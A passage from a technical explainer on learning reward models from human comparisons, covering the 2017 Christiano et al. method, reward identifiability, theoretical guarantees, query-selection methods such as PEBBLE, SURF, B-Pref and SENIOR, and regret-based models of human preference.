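With Hopper's eleven state entries and three torques as inputs, a network with two hidden layers of 64 units has about 5,200 adjustable weights. The 900 comparisons for the backflip supply at most 900 bits about them, so the network could easily memorise the labels. To limit this, the researchers held out $1/e$ of the data, about 37 per cent, as a validation set. They also penalised the squared weights, continually adjusting the penalty to keep the loss on the held-out labels between 1.1 and 1.5 times the loss on the training labels. A higher ratio is a sign of memorising, and a ratio close to one is a sign that the penalty is too strong for the network to fit the data well.

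The method also trained an ensemble, usually of three networks, and averaged their results. Each network had its own training set, made by drawing labels at random with replacement until the set was as large as the full dataset. Such a draw repeats some labels and misses about 37 per cent of them, the same as the held-out fraction. Averaging reduces the effect of chance errors in any one network. The disagreement between the networks is also a rough measure of uncertainty, which the method used to choose the next clips to show.

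Before averaging, the software normalised each network's rewards separately so that the network with the largest outputs wouldn't dominate the average. It then shifted the final rewards to a mean of zero and scaled them to a fixed standard deviation, which was 1 for the robots and 0.05 for Atari. Christiano and colleagues justify the shift by noting that the labels don't determine the overall level of the rewards. They also call the scale arbitrary, which is true for choosing a policy but not for predicting labels. Doubling every reward in the example above would raise the predicted probability from 0.731 to 0.881. The scale also affects policy training, because the algorithm adds a small bonus for varied actions. Fixing the scale keeps that bonus in proportion to the rewards.

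When the person answers that the clips are equally good, each clip gets a label of one half, so a tie has the same effect as half a win for each. In the example, a tie gives a loss of 0.813 and pushes the two returns towards each other with a strength of 0.231 per step. The loss is lowest when the returns are equal. Some other models give ties their own probability.

The last change concerns mistakes. Under the Bradley-Terry model, errors become vanishingly rare as the gap between two clips grows. Real people sometimes press the wrong key however obvious the answer is. Christiano and colleagues therefore assumed a 10 per cent chance that the person answers at random:

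$$\hat P' = 0.9\,\hat P + 0.05.$$

This turns 0.731 into 0.708, and no prediction can go below 0.05 or above 0.95. The effect on training is largest when a label contradicts a confident prediction. Suppose the predicted returns differ by 6 and the person picks the lower one. The adjustment reduces the push on each step from 0.998 to 0.043, because under the adjusted loss the label is probably a mistake. The drawback is that the correction is just as weak when the label is right and the network is wrong.

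The evidence for these changes is uneven. Christiano and colleagues report that the changes helped in early experiments, and they published runs without the ensemble and without the penalty on the weights, but none without the normalisation or the 10 per cent assumption. The published runs all used a simulated judge that never made mistakes, so a similar run without the 10 per cent assumption could not have shown whether it helps with human labels.

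### What the labels leave undetermined

Adding the same constant to the reward of every step leaves the comparison of two equally long clips unchanged. With an extra 2 per step, the sums of 1 and 0 in the example become 7 and 6, and the predicted probability is still 0.731. If the second clip had only its first two steps, the sums would be 1 and −0.3 and the probability 0.786. Adding 2 per step would then change the sums to 7 and 3.7 and raise the probability to 0.964. Labels on clips of unequal length therefore carry information about the constant, but the 2017 experiments used clips of equal length within each task.

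The constant doesn't affect which policy is best if every run lasts equally long, but it can if runs can end early. Suppose Hopper can either fall over after 10 steps or hop for 1,000, and the reward is −0.1 per step either way. Falling over is better, with a return of −1 instead of −100. Add 1 to every step's reward and the returns become 9 and 900, so hopping is better. Christiano and colleagues removed early endings from their tasks because the endings gave the agent hints about the goal, but the change also made the missing constant harmless.

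*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) examines more generally what unlimited comparisons would determine if people's choices followed the Bradley-Terry model exactly. If people compared possible clips of every length, the labels would determine the reward of everything that can happen in the environment, because one could compare a single step with an empty clip, whose return is zero, and calculate the step's reward from the odds that people prefer it. Nobody collects such comparisons, and the paper leaves open what happens when clips have a minimum or maximum length, as they do in practice.

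They do cover comparisons of whole trajectories. These leave open a change called *potential shaping*, which gives each state $s$ a number $\Phi(s)$, its potential, and changes the reward for moving from $s$ to $s'$ by

$$\gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s),$$

where $\gamma$ is the discount factor, slightly below one. If $\Phi$ is the height of the robot's torso, for example, the change rewards rising and penalises sinking. Added up over a whole trajectory with discounting, all the terms cancel except $-\Phi(s_0)$, which depends only on the starting state. Every policy that starts from $s_0$ gains or loses the same amount, so the best policy stays the same. Comparisons of whole trajectories can't detect the change if all starting states have the same potential. Comparisons of short clips usually can, since short clips begin and end in all sorts of states.

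Adding a constant to each step's reward is a special case, because a potential of $-c/(1-\gamma)$ in every state adds exactly $c$ to each step. This no longer works when runs can end early, as in the Hopper example, because a state in which the run has ended must have a potential of zero.

Comparisons also carry no information about the reward for transitions that never occur in the training environment. This doesn't matter as long as the agent stays in that environment. But if someone uses the same reward model to train a new policy in an environment where those transitions occur, their rewards depend only on how the network extrapolates.

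For language models, any part of the reward that depends only on the prompt cancels when two responses to the same prompt are compared, so it doesn't affect which one scores higher. *Direct Preference Optimization with Rating Information* (2026) uses this in a proof, where the set of candidate rewards need only include the true reward plus some function of the prompt.

Comparing responses to different prompts would remove this ambiguity. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) argues that the model allows such comparisons. It also proves that, if the scores of responses to each prompt follow a symmetric distribution with one peak, pairs from different prompts differ more in score on average than pairs from the same prompt, so people label them correctly more often. The proof assumes that a given gap in score is as easy to judge across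 prompts as within one, which seems doubtful when one response is a poem and the other is a tax calculation.

### When the order is enough

Human errors help us estimate how much better one outcome is than another. Suppose a safe action always earns a reward of 1, and a risky action earns either 3 or 0 with equal probability. The risky action is better on average, earning 1.5. A judge who never errs would rank the three outcomes in the same order if the best one earned 1.5 instead of 3, but the risky action would then average only 0.75, making the safe one better. A judge who follows the Bradley-Terry model would choose the best outcome over the middle one 88 per cent of the time if it earned 3 and 62 per cent if it earned 1.5, so the frequency of errors distinguishes the two cases.

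Skalse and colleagues prove more generally that noisy choices of this kind determine more about the reward than perfect ones, and that perfect choices may not be enough to find the best policy when the results of actions are uncertain. They warn that this depends heavily on the form of the noise. If people err for reasons unrelated to the gap in reward, the network's estimate of the gap, which it bases on the frequencies of their choices, would be wrong. In practice, a pair of clips usually gets just one label, so the network also has to estimate the frequencies by pooling similar pairs.

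Comparisons of clips several steps long supply some of this information even when the judge makes no errors. A single reward of 3 beats two rewards of 1, but a single reward of 1.5 does not. In some environments, perfect comparisons of clips determine everything about the reward except its scale, which does not affect the best policy. This may partly explain why the simulated judge in the 2017 experiments, which never erred, worked so well.

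For some uses, only the order of the rewards matters. One example from Sun and colleagues is drawing several responses from a language model and keeping the one with the highest score. Any reward that ranks the responses correctly leads to the same choice. The same holds for a *contextual bandit*, a task in which the agent makes one choice in each situation and gets its reward at once. Sun and colleagues conclude that the Bradley-Terry model is sufficient for these uses but not necessary, and propose an ordinary classifier as an alternative. The sizes of the gaps between rewards matter when the agent has to add up rewards over several steps, or weigh them against something else such as the bonus for varied actions.

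### Guarantees for deep networks

A network trained on a finite number of labels may not get close to what unlimited data would determine. Sun and colleagues study this problem for language models. Their network takes in an embedding, a list of numbers that represents a prompt and its response. They assume that the true reward is a smooth function of the embedding, that the network has a suitable size, and that training gets close to the lowest possible loss. Under these assumptions, the predicted choice probabilities converge on the true ones as the number of comparisons grows. The predicted differences in reward also converge on the true differences over most of the embedding space.

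Under the Bradley-Terry model, comparisons can determine the reward only up to an additive constant, which can differ between prompts if no comparison links them.

Converting predicted probabilities to rewards is much less accurate when one response is much better than the other. Moving a predicted probability from 0.50 to 0.51 changes the difference in reward by 0.04, but moving it from 0.98 to 0.99 changes it by 0.70. Sun and colleagues therefore recommend comparing responses that are fairly close in quality. This recommendation is in tension with their argument for comparing responses across prompts, which is that larger gaps in quality produce more accurate labels.

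Luo, Ge and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Guarantee of Reward Modeling Using Deep Neural Networks*, go further and bound the regret. For them this is the average true reward lost by taking the action that the network scores highest instead of the best one. They split the error in fitting the labels into a part due to limited data, which grows with the size of the network, and a part due to the network's inability to represent the true reward, which shrinks with it. With the best balance, and ignoring logarithmic factors, the squared error in the reward falls at least as fast as

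$$N^{-\beta/(d+2\beta)},$$

where $N$ is the number of comparisons, $d$ is the number of inputs, and $\beta$ measures how smooth the true reward is. With ten inputs and $\beta = 2$, the exponent is −1/7, so halving this bound takes 128 times as many comparisons.

The bound on regret scales as the squared error raised to the power $1/(3-2\alpha)$, where $\alpha$ lies between 0 and 1 and is higher when people's preferences are clearer. The share of situations in which the best action beats a rival with a probability below $\tfrac12 + t$ must be at most a constant times $t^{\alpha/(1-\alpha)}$. In the same example, halving the bound on regret takes about two million times as many comparisons without any assumption about clarity, and about 16,000 times as many with $\alpha = 0.5$. The multiple falls to 128 as $\alpha$ approaches 1.

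Luo and colleagues conclude that clear preferences make learning more efficient. This is consistent with the advice to compare close pairs, because the two concern different goals. If the best action has a much higher reward than the others, a rough estimate of the rewards is enough to identify it. Measuring the difference precisely requires comparisons whose outcomes are uncertain, as they are for close pairs.

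These bounds are worst cases and poor guides to how large a network should be. For ten inputs, $\beta = 2$ and 16,384 comparisons, Luo and colleagues' formulas give a network about a million units wide and 48,000 layers deep. In their simulation with the same numbers of inputs and training comparisons, they tried networks from 4 to 4,096 units wide and from 3 to 13 layers deep. Regret first fell and then rose as the networks grew, as the theory predicts, but a broad range of sizes gave regret close to the minimum.

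In a second simulation, they gave between 10 and 80 per cent of the pairs a choice probability drawn at random between 0.4 and 0.6, regardless of the true rewards. Regret rose with the share of such pairs, which they take as support for filtering out ambiguous comparisons. However, the experiment shows the harm from labels that don't reflect the reward. A pair that people find hard to judge because the two options are about equally good is informative, since it shows that the two rewards are close.

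Luo and colleagues also require that people compare every pair of actions reasonably often. A shared network removes the need to link every situation to every other, but the bound still fails if some action rarely appears in the comparisons.

A lemma in *Reward Learning from Best-of-$N$ Preference Data* (2026) shows that a reward function whose loss is close to the minimum also has reward differences close to those of the best-fitting function, provided that scores are bounded and the set of candidate functions is convex, meaning that the average of any two candidates is also a candidate. Networks of a fixed size generally don't form a convex set, and the best-fitting function may itself be far from the true reward. *VRM* (2026) bounds how often a reward model that infers hidden variables before scoring a response ranks a new pair wrongly, but a model can rank most pairs correctly and still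 get the size of the reward differences wrong.

The 2017 method falls outside most of this theory. Luo and colleagues analyse comparisons of single actions and leave trajectories to future work, and Sun and colleagues analyse single responses. Neither result covers a network that must divide credit for one label among dozens of steps. Luo and colleagues also assume, as does *VRM*, that comparisons are independent draws from one fixed source, but the clips in the 2017 experiments came from a policy that kept changing in response to the reward model.

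## Collecting comparisons while the agent learns

As an agent improves, it does things that don't appear in any of the clips people have labelled, so the reward model has to extrapolate to score them. The online method addresses this by having people label clips of the agent's latest behaviour throughout training.

Christiano and colleagues ran labelling, reward fitting and policy training at the same time, without pausing any of them for the others. The policy kept training on the rewards that the latest version of the reward model predicted.

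### A reward that changes during training

In this loop the reward changes while the policy is still learning to maximise it. Suppose the first labels make the network assign too much reward to leaning forward. The policy learns to lean and tries other actions less and less. When later labels lower the reward for leaning, the policy may no longer try the actions that would now score well.

Christiano and colleagues therefore chose *on-policy* algorithms, which learn only from fresh experience and cope fairly well with a changing reward. The algorithm they used for the robots limits how far the policy can move in a single update. This limit can leave the agent exploring too little if the reward shifts, so they tuned the bonus for varied actions and left the other policy-training settings alone.

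They also asked for more labels early in training. A quarter of the robot comparisons showed an untrained policy moving at random. The labelling rate then fell to half its initial level after two million steps and a tenth after 18 million. In the Atari games, they trained the reward model on 500 comparisons before the policy started learning, because a policy that begins with an untrained reward model might learn bad behaviour and never unlearn it. The Atari reward model also used only the latest 3,000 labels, so that labels on old behaviour would not outweigh those on new behaviour.

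### The experiments of 2017

The clips lasted one to two seconds. Longer clips gave the reward model more information per comparison but less per frame. With very short clips, people spent most of their time working out what was happening, so the researchers chose the shortest length at which viewing time grew in proportion to clip length. The paid labellers took three to five seconds per answer, and each task required between 30 minutes and five hours of human time.

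On eight simulated robotics tasks, Christiano and colleagues compared 700 human labels with 350, 700 and 1,400 synthetic ones from the simulated judge. With 700 labels, the method nearly matched ordinary reinforcement learning on the true reward, though training was less stable. Depending on the task, human labels ranged from half as efficient as synthetic ones to equally efficient, but on the Ant robot they did clearly better, apparently because the instructions told people to prefer clips in which the robot stood upright. The built-in reward had a similar bonus, but it worked less well. The evidence on human labels is limited because they were tested in only one run per task, against an average of five for synthetic labels, and one of the researchers supplied the labels for two of the eight tasks.

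The seven Atari games were harder. On *BeamRider* and *Pong*, 3,300 synthetic labels were enough to match or come close to training on the true score. On *Seaquest* and *Qbert* the agent got near that level more slowly, and on *Space Invaders* and *Breakout* it improved but never reached it. The 5,500 human labels per game usually did about as well as the same number of synthetic labels or slightly worse, and often about as well as 40 per cent fewer synthetic labels. With human labels the *Qbert* agent never cleared the first level, perhaps because short clips of that game are confusing. In the driving game *Enduro*, the agent trained on human labels did better than one trained on the true score with a comparable algorithm. An agent that acts at random rarely overtakes another car, so it seldom earns a reward, but people gave it credit for getting closer to overtaking.

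Besides the backflip, the researchers taught two behaviours that had no built-in reward, and again supplied the labels themselves. A two-legged robot learned to move forward on one leg after 800 comparisons, and a car in *Enduro* learned to stay level with the traffic after about 1,300, although changes of scenery disrupted this. Nobody could score either behaviour numerically, so the evidence is a set of videos.

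Christiano and colleagues estimated that an Atari run cost about $25 in computing and $36 in labour, for 5,000 labels at the US minimum wage. They concluded that reducing the number of labels further would bring diminishing returns, but most later work on the online loop has aimed to reduce it.

### Choosing which clips to compare

The reward model learns much more from some comparisons than from others. Suppose an ensemble has $M$ networks, and network $m$ predicts that the person will choose the first clip of a pair with probability $p_m$. Let $\bar p$ be the average of these predictions.

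*Ensemble disagreement* is the variance of the $p_m$. Christiano and colleagues drew ten times as many candidate pairs as they needed and showed people the ones with the highest variance.

A simpler measure is $\bar p(1-\bar p)$, which is largest when the average prediction is one half. It equals the variance of the answer itself, counted as 1 or 0, and it splits into two parts:

$$\bar p(1-\bar p) = \frac1M\sum_m p_m(1-p_m) + \frac1M\sum_m (p_m-\bar p)^2.$$

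The first part is the randomness the networks predict in the person's answer, which further labelling would not remove. The second part is the disagreement among the networks.

*Information gain* measures how much the answer should reduce our uncertainty about which network is right, if we start by treating them all as equally likely:

$$I = H(\bar p) - \frac1M\sum_m H(p_m), \qquad H(p) = -p\log_2 p-(1-p)\log_2(1-p).$$

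Here $H$ is the entropy of a yes-or-no answer, in bits. For an ensemble of three, the measures rank the following pairs differently.

| Pair | Predictions | $\bar p(1-\bar p)$ | Disagreement | Information gain (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.30, 0.50, 0.70 | 0.250 | 0.027 | 0.079 |
| B | 0.01, 0.01, 0.31 | 0.098 | 0.020 | 0.148 |
| C | 0.50, 0.50, 0.50 | 0.250 | 0 | 0 |

Pair C shows the weakness of $\bar p(1-\bar p)$. All three networks give each answer a probability of 0.5, so neither answer would favour one network over another, yet C ties with A for the highest score.

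Pair A ranks above pair B by disagreement but below it by information gain. If the person chooses the first clip of pair B, the probability that the third network is right rises from 33 to 94 per cent, because the other two gave that choice a very low probability. No answer to pair A raises the probability that any one network is right above 47 per cent. The person chooses the first clip of pair B only 11 per cent of the time, but that choice is informative enough to give B the higher information gain on average.

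This advantage depends on trusting surprising answers. If people answer at random 10 per cent of the time, the rate assumed in the 2017 method, the gains become 0.087 bits for B and 0.064 bits for A. At a high enough error rate, A would have the larger gain.

The ideal measure for choosing comparisons is the expected value of information, meaning how much better the agent would become after learning from the answer. Information gain is a less suitable measure because it also counts what we learn about parts of the reward that don't affect the agent's behavior. *PEBBLE* (Lee, Smith and Abbeel, 2021) points out that calculating the expected value of information would require averaging over every trajectory the updated policy might produce, which is infeasible.

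Selecting clips by how much the networks disagreed had mixed results in 2017. Some tasks went better when Christiano and colleagues chose clips at random instead. They call disagreement a crude approximation and don't explain the result further. One possibility is that three networks trained on overlapping data disagree most about odd clips that a competent policy would never produce.

### PEBBLE: better early clips and reusable experience

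Lee and colleagues designed PEBBLE to reduce two other sources of waste. First, an untrained robot moves erratically, so the first clips look much alike and are hard to judge. Second, on-policy algorithms discard experience after each update, so the agent needs a great deal of it.

1. **Explore without a reward.** Before anyone labels anything, the agent trains on an artificial reward for novelty, $\ln\lVert s - s^{(k)}\rVert$, where $s^{(k)}$ is the $k$-th nearest state to $s$ among those it has already visited. A state far from all earlier ones scores highly, so the agent learns to produce varied and more coherent movements.
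2. **Ask and fit.** At regular intervals the software selects pairs of clips, a teacher compares them, and the reward model trains on all the labels so far with the usual Bradley-Terry loss.
3. **Relabel.** The updated reward model assigns new rewards to every step in the agent's memory.
4. **Train the policy.** An *off-policy* algorithm, Soft Actor-Critic, learns from both old and new experience. The agent then returns to step 2.

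Relabelling lets the algorithm reuse old experience. Suppose the memory holds a reward of 0.8 for leaning forward, but the reward model, after training on new labels, now assigns it −0.2. Without step 3, the algorithm would keep learning from the outdated 0.8. Christiano's group had avoided this problem by using only fresh experience. Relabelling takes some computing but no human time, which seems worthwhile when labels are the scarce resource.

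Lee and colleagues tried choosing pairs at random, by ensemble disagreement, and by the entropy of the predicted answer, which ranks pairs in the same order as $p(1-p)$. They report that PEBBLE outperformed earlier preference-based methods on simulated walking and robot-arm tasks, and that it learned new behaviours from people who labelled clips in real time.

### SURF: learning from pairs nobody has labelled

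The agent's memory contains far more pairs of clips than anyone could compare. *SURF* (Park, Seo and colleagues, 2022) extends PEBBLE with two ways of using these pairs.

The first is *pseudo-labelling*, which treats the reward model's prediction for an unlabelled pair as a teacher's answer if the model's confidence is high enough. The threshold was 0.99 on some tasks and 0.999 on others, which correspond to differences in predicted return of 4.6 and 6.9. In each session the software drew ten unlabelled pairs for every labelled one.

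The other is *temporal cropping*. The software shortens each clip to a random stretch, of the same length for both, and keeps the original label. This assumes the person would have made the same choice from the slightly shorter clips. The assumption fails if cropping removes the fall or successful grasp that the choice was based on.

Without cropping, pseudo-labels would change the network very little. If it already predicts the labelled answer with 99 per cent confidence, the loss gradient for each step's reward has a magnitude of only 0.01, compared with 0.5 for a real label on a pair it had predicted at 50 per cent. But the software crops the clips after assigning the pseudo-label, and the network may be only 80 per cent confident on the cropped pair, which raises the magnitude to 0.2. Much of the benefit of unlabelled pairs probably comes from training the network to make the same prediction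 for long and short versions of the same behaviour. This training can also reinforce a confident mistake.

Park and colleagues report a success rate of about 100 per cent on a complex robot-arm task after a few hundred comparisons, where PEBBLE alone reached about 50 per cent. The labels came from a program that had access to the true reward and made no mistakes. A reward model trained on human errors could more often make wrong predictions with high confidence, and this experiment doesn't measure how much that would matter.

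### B-Pref: simulated teachers with human failings

Perfect synthetic labels make experiments quick and repeatable, but people err, tire and overlook things. Lee, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *B-Pref*, built a benchmark of simulated teachers that imitate some of these failings. A teacher chooses clip $i$ over clip $j$ with probability

$$P(\sigma^i \succ \sigma^j) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\beta(G_i-G_j)}}, \qquad G_i = \sum_{t=1}^{H}\gamma^{H-t}\,r(s^i_t,a^i_t),$$

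where $H$ is the number of steps in the clip. The constant $\beta$ sets how reliable the teacher is, with $\beta = 0$ giving pure guesswork and an infinite $\beta$ giving perfect choices. The factor $\gamma$ reduces the weight of earlier steps. The benchmark changes one thing at a time.

| Teacher | Behaviour |
|---|---|
| Oracle | Always picks the clip with the higher true return |
| Stochastic | Follows the Bradley-Terry model, with $\beta = 1$ |
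| Mistake | Like the oracle, but reverses 10 per cent of its answers |
| Skip | Refuses to answer if both clips are poor |
| Equal | Declares a tie if the returns are close |
| Myopic | Uses $\gamma = 0.9$, so recent steps count most |

The myopic teacher gives little weight to the start of a clip. In a clip of 50 steps, the last ten carry 65 per cent of the weight, and the first step carries less than one per cent of the weight of the last. The skip and equal teachers use a threshold of a tenth of the reward the current policy earns in a typical clip, so the threshold rises as the agent improves.

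Lee and colleagues tested PEBBLE and an updated version of the 2017 method on two walking tasks and two robot-arm tasks, with ten runs of each. PEBBLE did better in most cases. Both methods learned fairly well from the oracle, skip and equal teachers, but often performed poorly with the mistake and stochastic teachers, which give wrong labels. Lee and colleagues show the size of these drops in charts but don't give numbers for them in the text.

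The stochastic teacher causes trouble even though it follows the Bradley-Terry model exactly. Skalse and colleagues showed that this kind of noise makes it possible to infer the sizes of reward gaps, but their result assumes unlimited labels. When the number of labels is fixed, each noisy label gives less information about which clip was better.

On the four-legged walking task, the equal and skip teachers were more useful than the oracle. The oracle must pick a winner even when two clips are almost equally good, and the training loss gives that choice the same weight as any other. Labeling such a pair a tie trains the network to predict similar returns for both clips, which is more accurate.

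In the benchmark, Lee and colleagues also tested a possible remedy for wrong labels. They replaced labels of 1 and 0 with 0.95 and 0.05, and found only marginal gains with the mistake teacher. They present this as following the 2017 method, but that method adjusted the network's prediction instead of the label. When a label contradicts a confident prediction, the 2017 adjustment almost cancels the push on each step, while softening the label barely reduces it, from 0.998 to 0.948 in the earlier example. So the experiment doesn't show whether the original correction helps.

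Choosing pairs by uncertainty, measured as disagreement or entropy, worked better than choosing at random on the four-legged walking task, even though the equal teacher declared more ties among those pairs. Selecting pairs to be as different as possible from one another did no better than random choice. Asking more questions early or late made little difference on most tasks, which casts doubt on how much the declining schedule used in 2017 contributed.

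The benchmark's budgets ranged from 500 to 2,000 comparisons for walking and from 10,000 to 20,000 for the robot arm. At three to five seconds each, 20,000 comparisons would take a person 17 to 28 hours.

### SENIOR: clips that differ visibly

In *SENIOR*, Ni, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue that uncertain pairs are often poor choices for a person to label. For example, the networks may disagree about a clip in which the robot arm barely moves, but a label on it teaches the agent little about the task. Their method selects pairs by movement instead. It estimates how spread out the positions of the robot's hand are within each clip and keeps the 30 per cent of pairs with the greatest spread. From these, it selects the pairs whose clips differ most in their main direction of motion.

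SENIOR also changes how the agent explores. It adds a bonus to the learned reward for positions that are common in the labelled preference data but that the agent has rarely visited. The bonus shrinks during training, so the learned reward increasingly determines what the agent does.

Ni and colleagues tested this on six simulated tasks, such as opening or locking a door, with 250 comparisons for four of the tasks and 1,000 for the other two. After a million steps, PEBBLE succeeded 53 per cent of the time on average, and adding SENIOR raised this to 86 per cent. Adding SENIOR to a stronger training scheme, Meta-Reward-Net, raised the success rate from 54 to 97 per cent. On the door-locking task, this combination came close to 100 per cent with 250 comparisons, where other methods needed 1,000 or more. Each figure averages five runs.

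All the labels were synthetic. The case for SENIOR is partly that people find its pairs easier to judge, but a pair's difficulty makes no difference to a program that reads off the true reward. The gains must therefore come from elsewhere, perhaps from clips that show more of the task and from the exploration bonus. The method might do better with people than these results suggest, since they should make fewer mistakes on easier pairs. Fewer mistakes would matter, because success rates on two tasks dropped sharply when the researchers made 10 per cent of the labels wrong.

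They also ran the policies on a real robot arm, after retraining them in simulations that matched the laboratory set-up. In 20 attempts per task, the best policy from SENIOR opened a door 85 per cent of the time and closed a box 60 per cent of the time. The success rates for five other methods were 30 to 55 per cent for the door and 10 to 35 per cent for the box. These trials test how well the policies transfer to real hardware, not how well the method learns from people.

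### Experimental design for queries

In *Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Schlaginhaufen, Ouhamma and Kamgarpour (2025) apply optimal experimental design to comparisons of trajectories. This is the statistical theory of how to choose measurements that estimate unknown quantities most efficiently. They assume that the reward is a weighted sum of known features, with an unknown weight vector $\theta$. Each comparison then has a vector $x$, the difference between the two trajectories' total features, and the Bradley-Terry probability depends only on $\theta^\top x$.

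The algorithm keeps a matrix $V$ that records which directions the past comparisons have covered. It starts as a multiple of the identity matrix, and each comparison adds $xx^\top$ to it. The logarithm of its determinant measures the information collected so far, and one more comparison adds

$$\ln\big(1 + x^\top V^{-1}x\big).$$

Suppose the two features are speed and height, and $V$ starts as the identity matrix. Comparing two trajectories that differ by 2 in speed adds $\ln 5 = 1.61$. Repeating that comparison adds only $\ln 1.8 = 0.59$, while comparing two trajectories that differ by 1 in height adds $\ln 2 = 0.69$. The height comparison is now the better choice, even though its trajectories differ less.

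Unlike the ensemble measures, this formula does not depend on the predicted answer, so it can select a pair whose outcome is almost certain. This effect appears in the theory as a factor $\kappa$, the largest possible value of $1/(p(1-p))$. The bound on the total reward lost during training grows with the square root of $\kappa$, which is about 101 if the most lopsided comparison has a 99 per cent favourite.

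To generate trajectories worth comparing, the algorithm draws a random $\theta$ from a bell curve around its current estimate, wider in the directions where that estimate is least certain, and trains a policy for that $\theta$. It collects unlabelled pairs until the determinant of the matrix would have grown by a set factor, then selects the most informative ones. It can stop selecting early once the chosen pairs carry as much information as labelling every pair in the batch once. It sends the chosen pairs for labelling together, so several people can label at the same time and the agent does not have to pause for each answer.

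Schlaginhaufen and colleagues prove that the batching and selection increase their bound on lost reward only by a constant factor. They can't guarantee fewer labels in every case, because earlier work showed that in the worst case the number of comparisons must grow in proportion to the number of rounds. They tested the method on balancing a pole on a simulated cart, using synthetic labels and ten runs. Even the version without selection used at most 150 comparisons and performed about as well as training on the true reward. The version with selection reached the highest performance with significantly fewer comparisons. This task is much easier than those in the other experiments, and because the reward is linear, the method doesn't have to measure a neural network's uncertainty. The researchers say that harder tasks and human labels would provide a stronger test.

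## How human choices depart from the model, and what can replace it

The simulated judges in most of these experiments compared clips by adding up the true reward in each. The Bradley-Terry loss assumes that people do the same, so those experiments could not show whether they do. The loss rests on several assumptions that can fail separately: every step counts equally towards a clip's score, the logistic curve turns differences in score into probabilities, and one score per clip is enough to predict every comparison.

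### Judging decisions instead of totals

A robot in a maze might receive a reward of −1 at every step until it reaches the exit. Suppose two clips begin five steps from the exit. In the first, the robot takes two steps towards the exit, and in the second it takes two steps away. Each clip has a return of −2, so the Bradley-Terry model predicts that people will choose each one half the time, but most people would presumably prefer the first.

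Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, propose that people compare *regret* instead, meaning how far a clip falls short of the best possible decisions. Let $V^*(s)$ be the highest return that any policy can expect from state $s$ onwards. If actions have predictable results, the regret of a clip that starts in $s_0$ and ends in $s_k$ is

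$$\text{regret}(\sigma) = V^*(s_0) - \big(R(\sigma) + V^*(s_k)\big),$$

and the choice probability is the logistic function of the difference in regret:

$$P(\sigma^1 \succ \sigma^2) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{\,\text{regret}(\sigma^1) - \text{regret}(\sigma^2)}}.$$

In the maze, $V^*$ is minus the number of steps to the exit. The first clip ends three steps away, so its regret is −5 − (−2 − 3) = 0. The second ends seven steps away, so its regret is −5 − (−2 − 7) = 4. The model now gives the first clip a 98 per cent chance of being preferred.

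Unlike the sum of rewards, this formula takes account of where a clip begins and ends. Knox and colleagues give the example of two cars near a brick wall. One speeds towards the wall, but the clip stops before the impact, so the car has not yet lost any reward. The other starts on course for a crash but escapes with a scrape, and so loses some reward. A model based on summed reward predicts that people will prefer the first clip, while one based on regret predicts that they will prefer the second.

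When results depend on chance, the definition changes to

$$\text{regret}(\sigma) = \sum_t \big[V^*(s_t) - Q^*(s_t,a_t)\big],$$

where $Q^*(s,a)$ is the expected return from taking action $a$ and making the best decisions afterwards. Suppose a lottery ticket costs 1 and has a one-in-a-thousand chance of paying 100. Buying it loses 0.9 on average, so the purchase has a regret of 0.9 whether or not the ticket wins. Summed reward gives the winning purchase a score of 99, which makes it a near-certain favourite over walking past the shop. Knox and colleagues suspect that people can judge either the decision or the outcome, depending on their training and on how the interface puts the question. They suggest the first formula for people who judge outcomes, because it leaves the effects of luck in.

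Knox and colleagues also prove that unlimited choices based on regret determine a reward function with the same best policies as the true one. Choices based on summed reward don't guarantee this in three cases: when people never err, when runs from the same state can differ in length, and when every clip is a single step. The maze illustrates the second case. If each step earned +1 instead of −1, the best policy would be never to leave, yet all two-step clips that stop short of the exit would still tie on summed reward. People who judge by regret would choose differently under the two rewards, because heading for the exit is the better decision only when each step earns −1. Skalse and colleagues' more favourable result for summed reward relied on comparing clips of different lengths, whereas Knox and colleagues assume that both clips in a pair are equally long.

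The human evidence comes from a grid world, where Knox and colleagues collected people's preferences and found that regret predicted them better than summed reward did. Rewards learned with the regret model also led to policies that served people's interests better. Because nothing in the grid world happened by chance, the data can't show whether people favor good decisions or lucky outcomes.

The regret model has weaknesses too. It assumes people recognise the best action when they see it, which is less likely on less familiar tasks. It is also harder to train, because $V^*$ depends on the reward that the network is still learning. The proof assumes exact regret values, but the experiments used an approximation.

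The ordinary method can still work if people choose by regret. Regret is a sum over steps of $V^*(s)-Q^*(s,a)$, and the negative of this quantity is the *advantage* of an action, which is zero for the best action and negative for any other. A network trained with the usual loss can therefore fit people's choices perfectly by outputting advantages instead of rewards. An agent that maximises total advantage still finds the best policy, because the total reaches its maximum of zero only if every action is optimal. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking It for Reward* (2024) examines this case, and contrastive preference learning uses the same idea to train a policy directly.

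The reply fails when the missing constant affects behavior. Preferences between equal-length clips are the same whether the reward is the advantage or the advantage plus 2. In the maze, standing still has an advantage of −1, so with 2 added the robot would earn 1 for every step it stood still and would never leave.

The regret and summed-reward models make identical predictions when comparing complete runs that begin in the same state and involve no chance, because the starting values cancel and the final values are zero. Two complete responses to the same prompt meet these conditions. The choice between the models therefore matters mainly for short clips.

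Researchers can also change how people answer instead of changing the model. Christiano and colleagues had already told their labellers to judge only what happened within the clip. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025), Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues tested three ways to bring people's answers closer to the model: displaying the quantities the model assumes people compare, training people to follow the model, and rewording the question. All three had significant effects. This seems an easy remedy where a project trains its own labellers, but it can't help with choices people have already made.

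### Steps that count for more than others

Regret still gives every step equal weight, although a single moment can decide how a person judges a clip. Kim, Park and colleagues (2023), in *Preference Transformer*, let the network learn how much each step matters. A transformer, the kind of network behind most language models, reads the clip in order and gives each step a reward $\hat r_t$ that can depend on everything up to that point. Another layer then looks at the whole clip and assigns each step a weight $w_t$. The weights are positive and add up to one. The clip's score is

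$$\sum_t w_t\,\hat r_t,$$

and the Bradley-Terry formula turns the difference between two scores into a probability.

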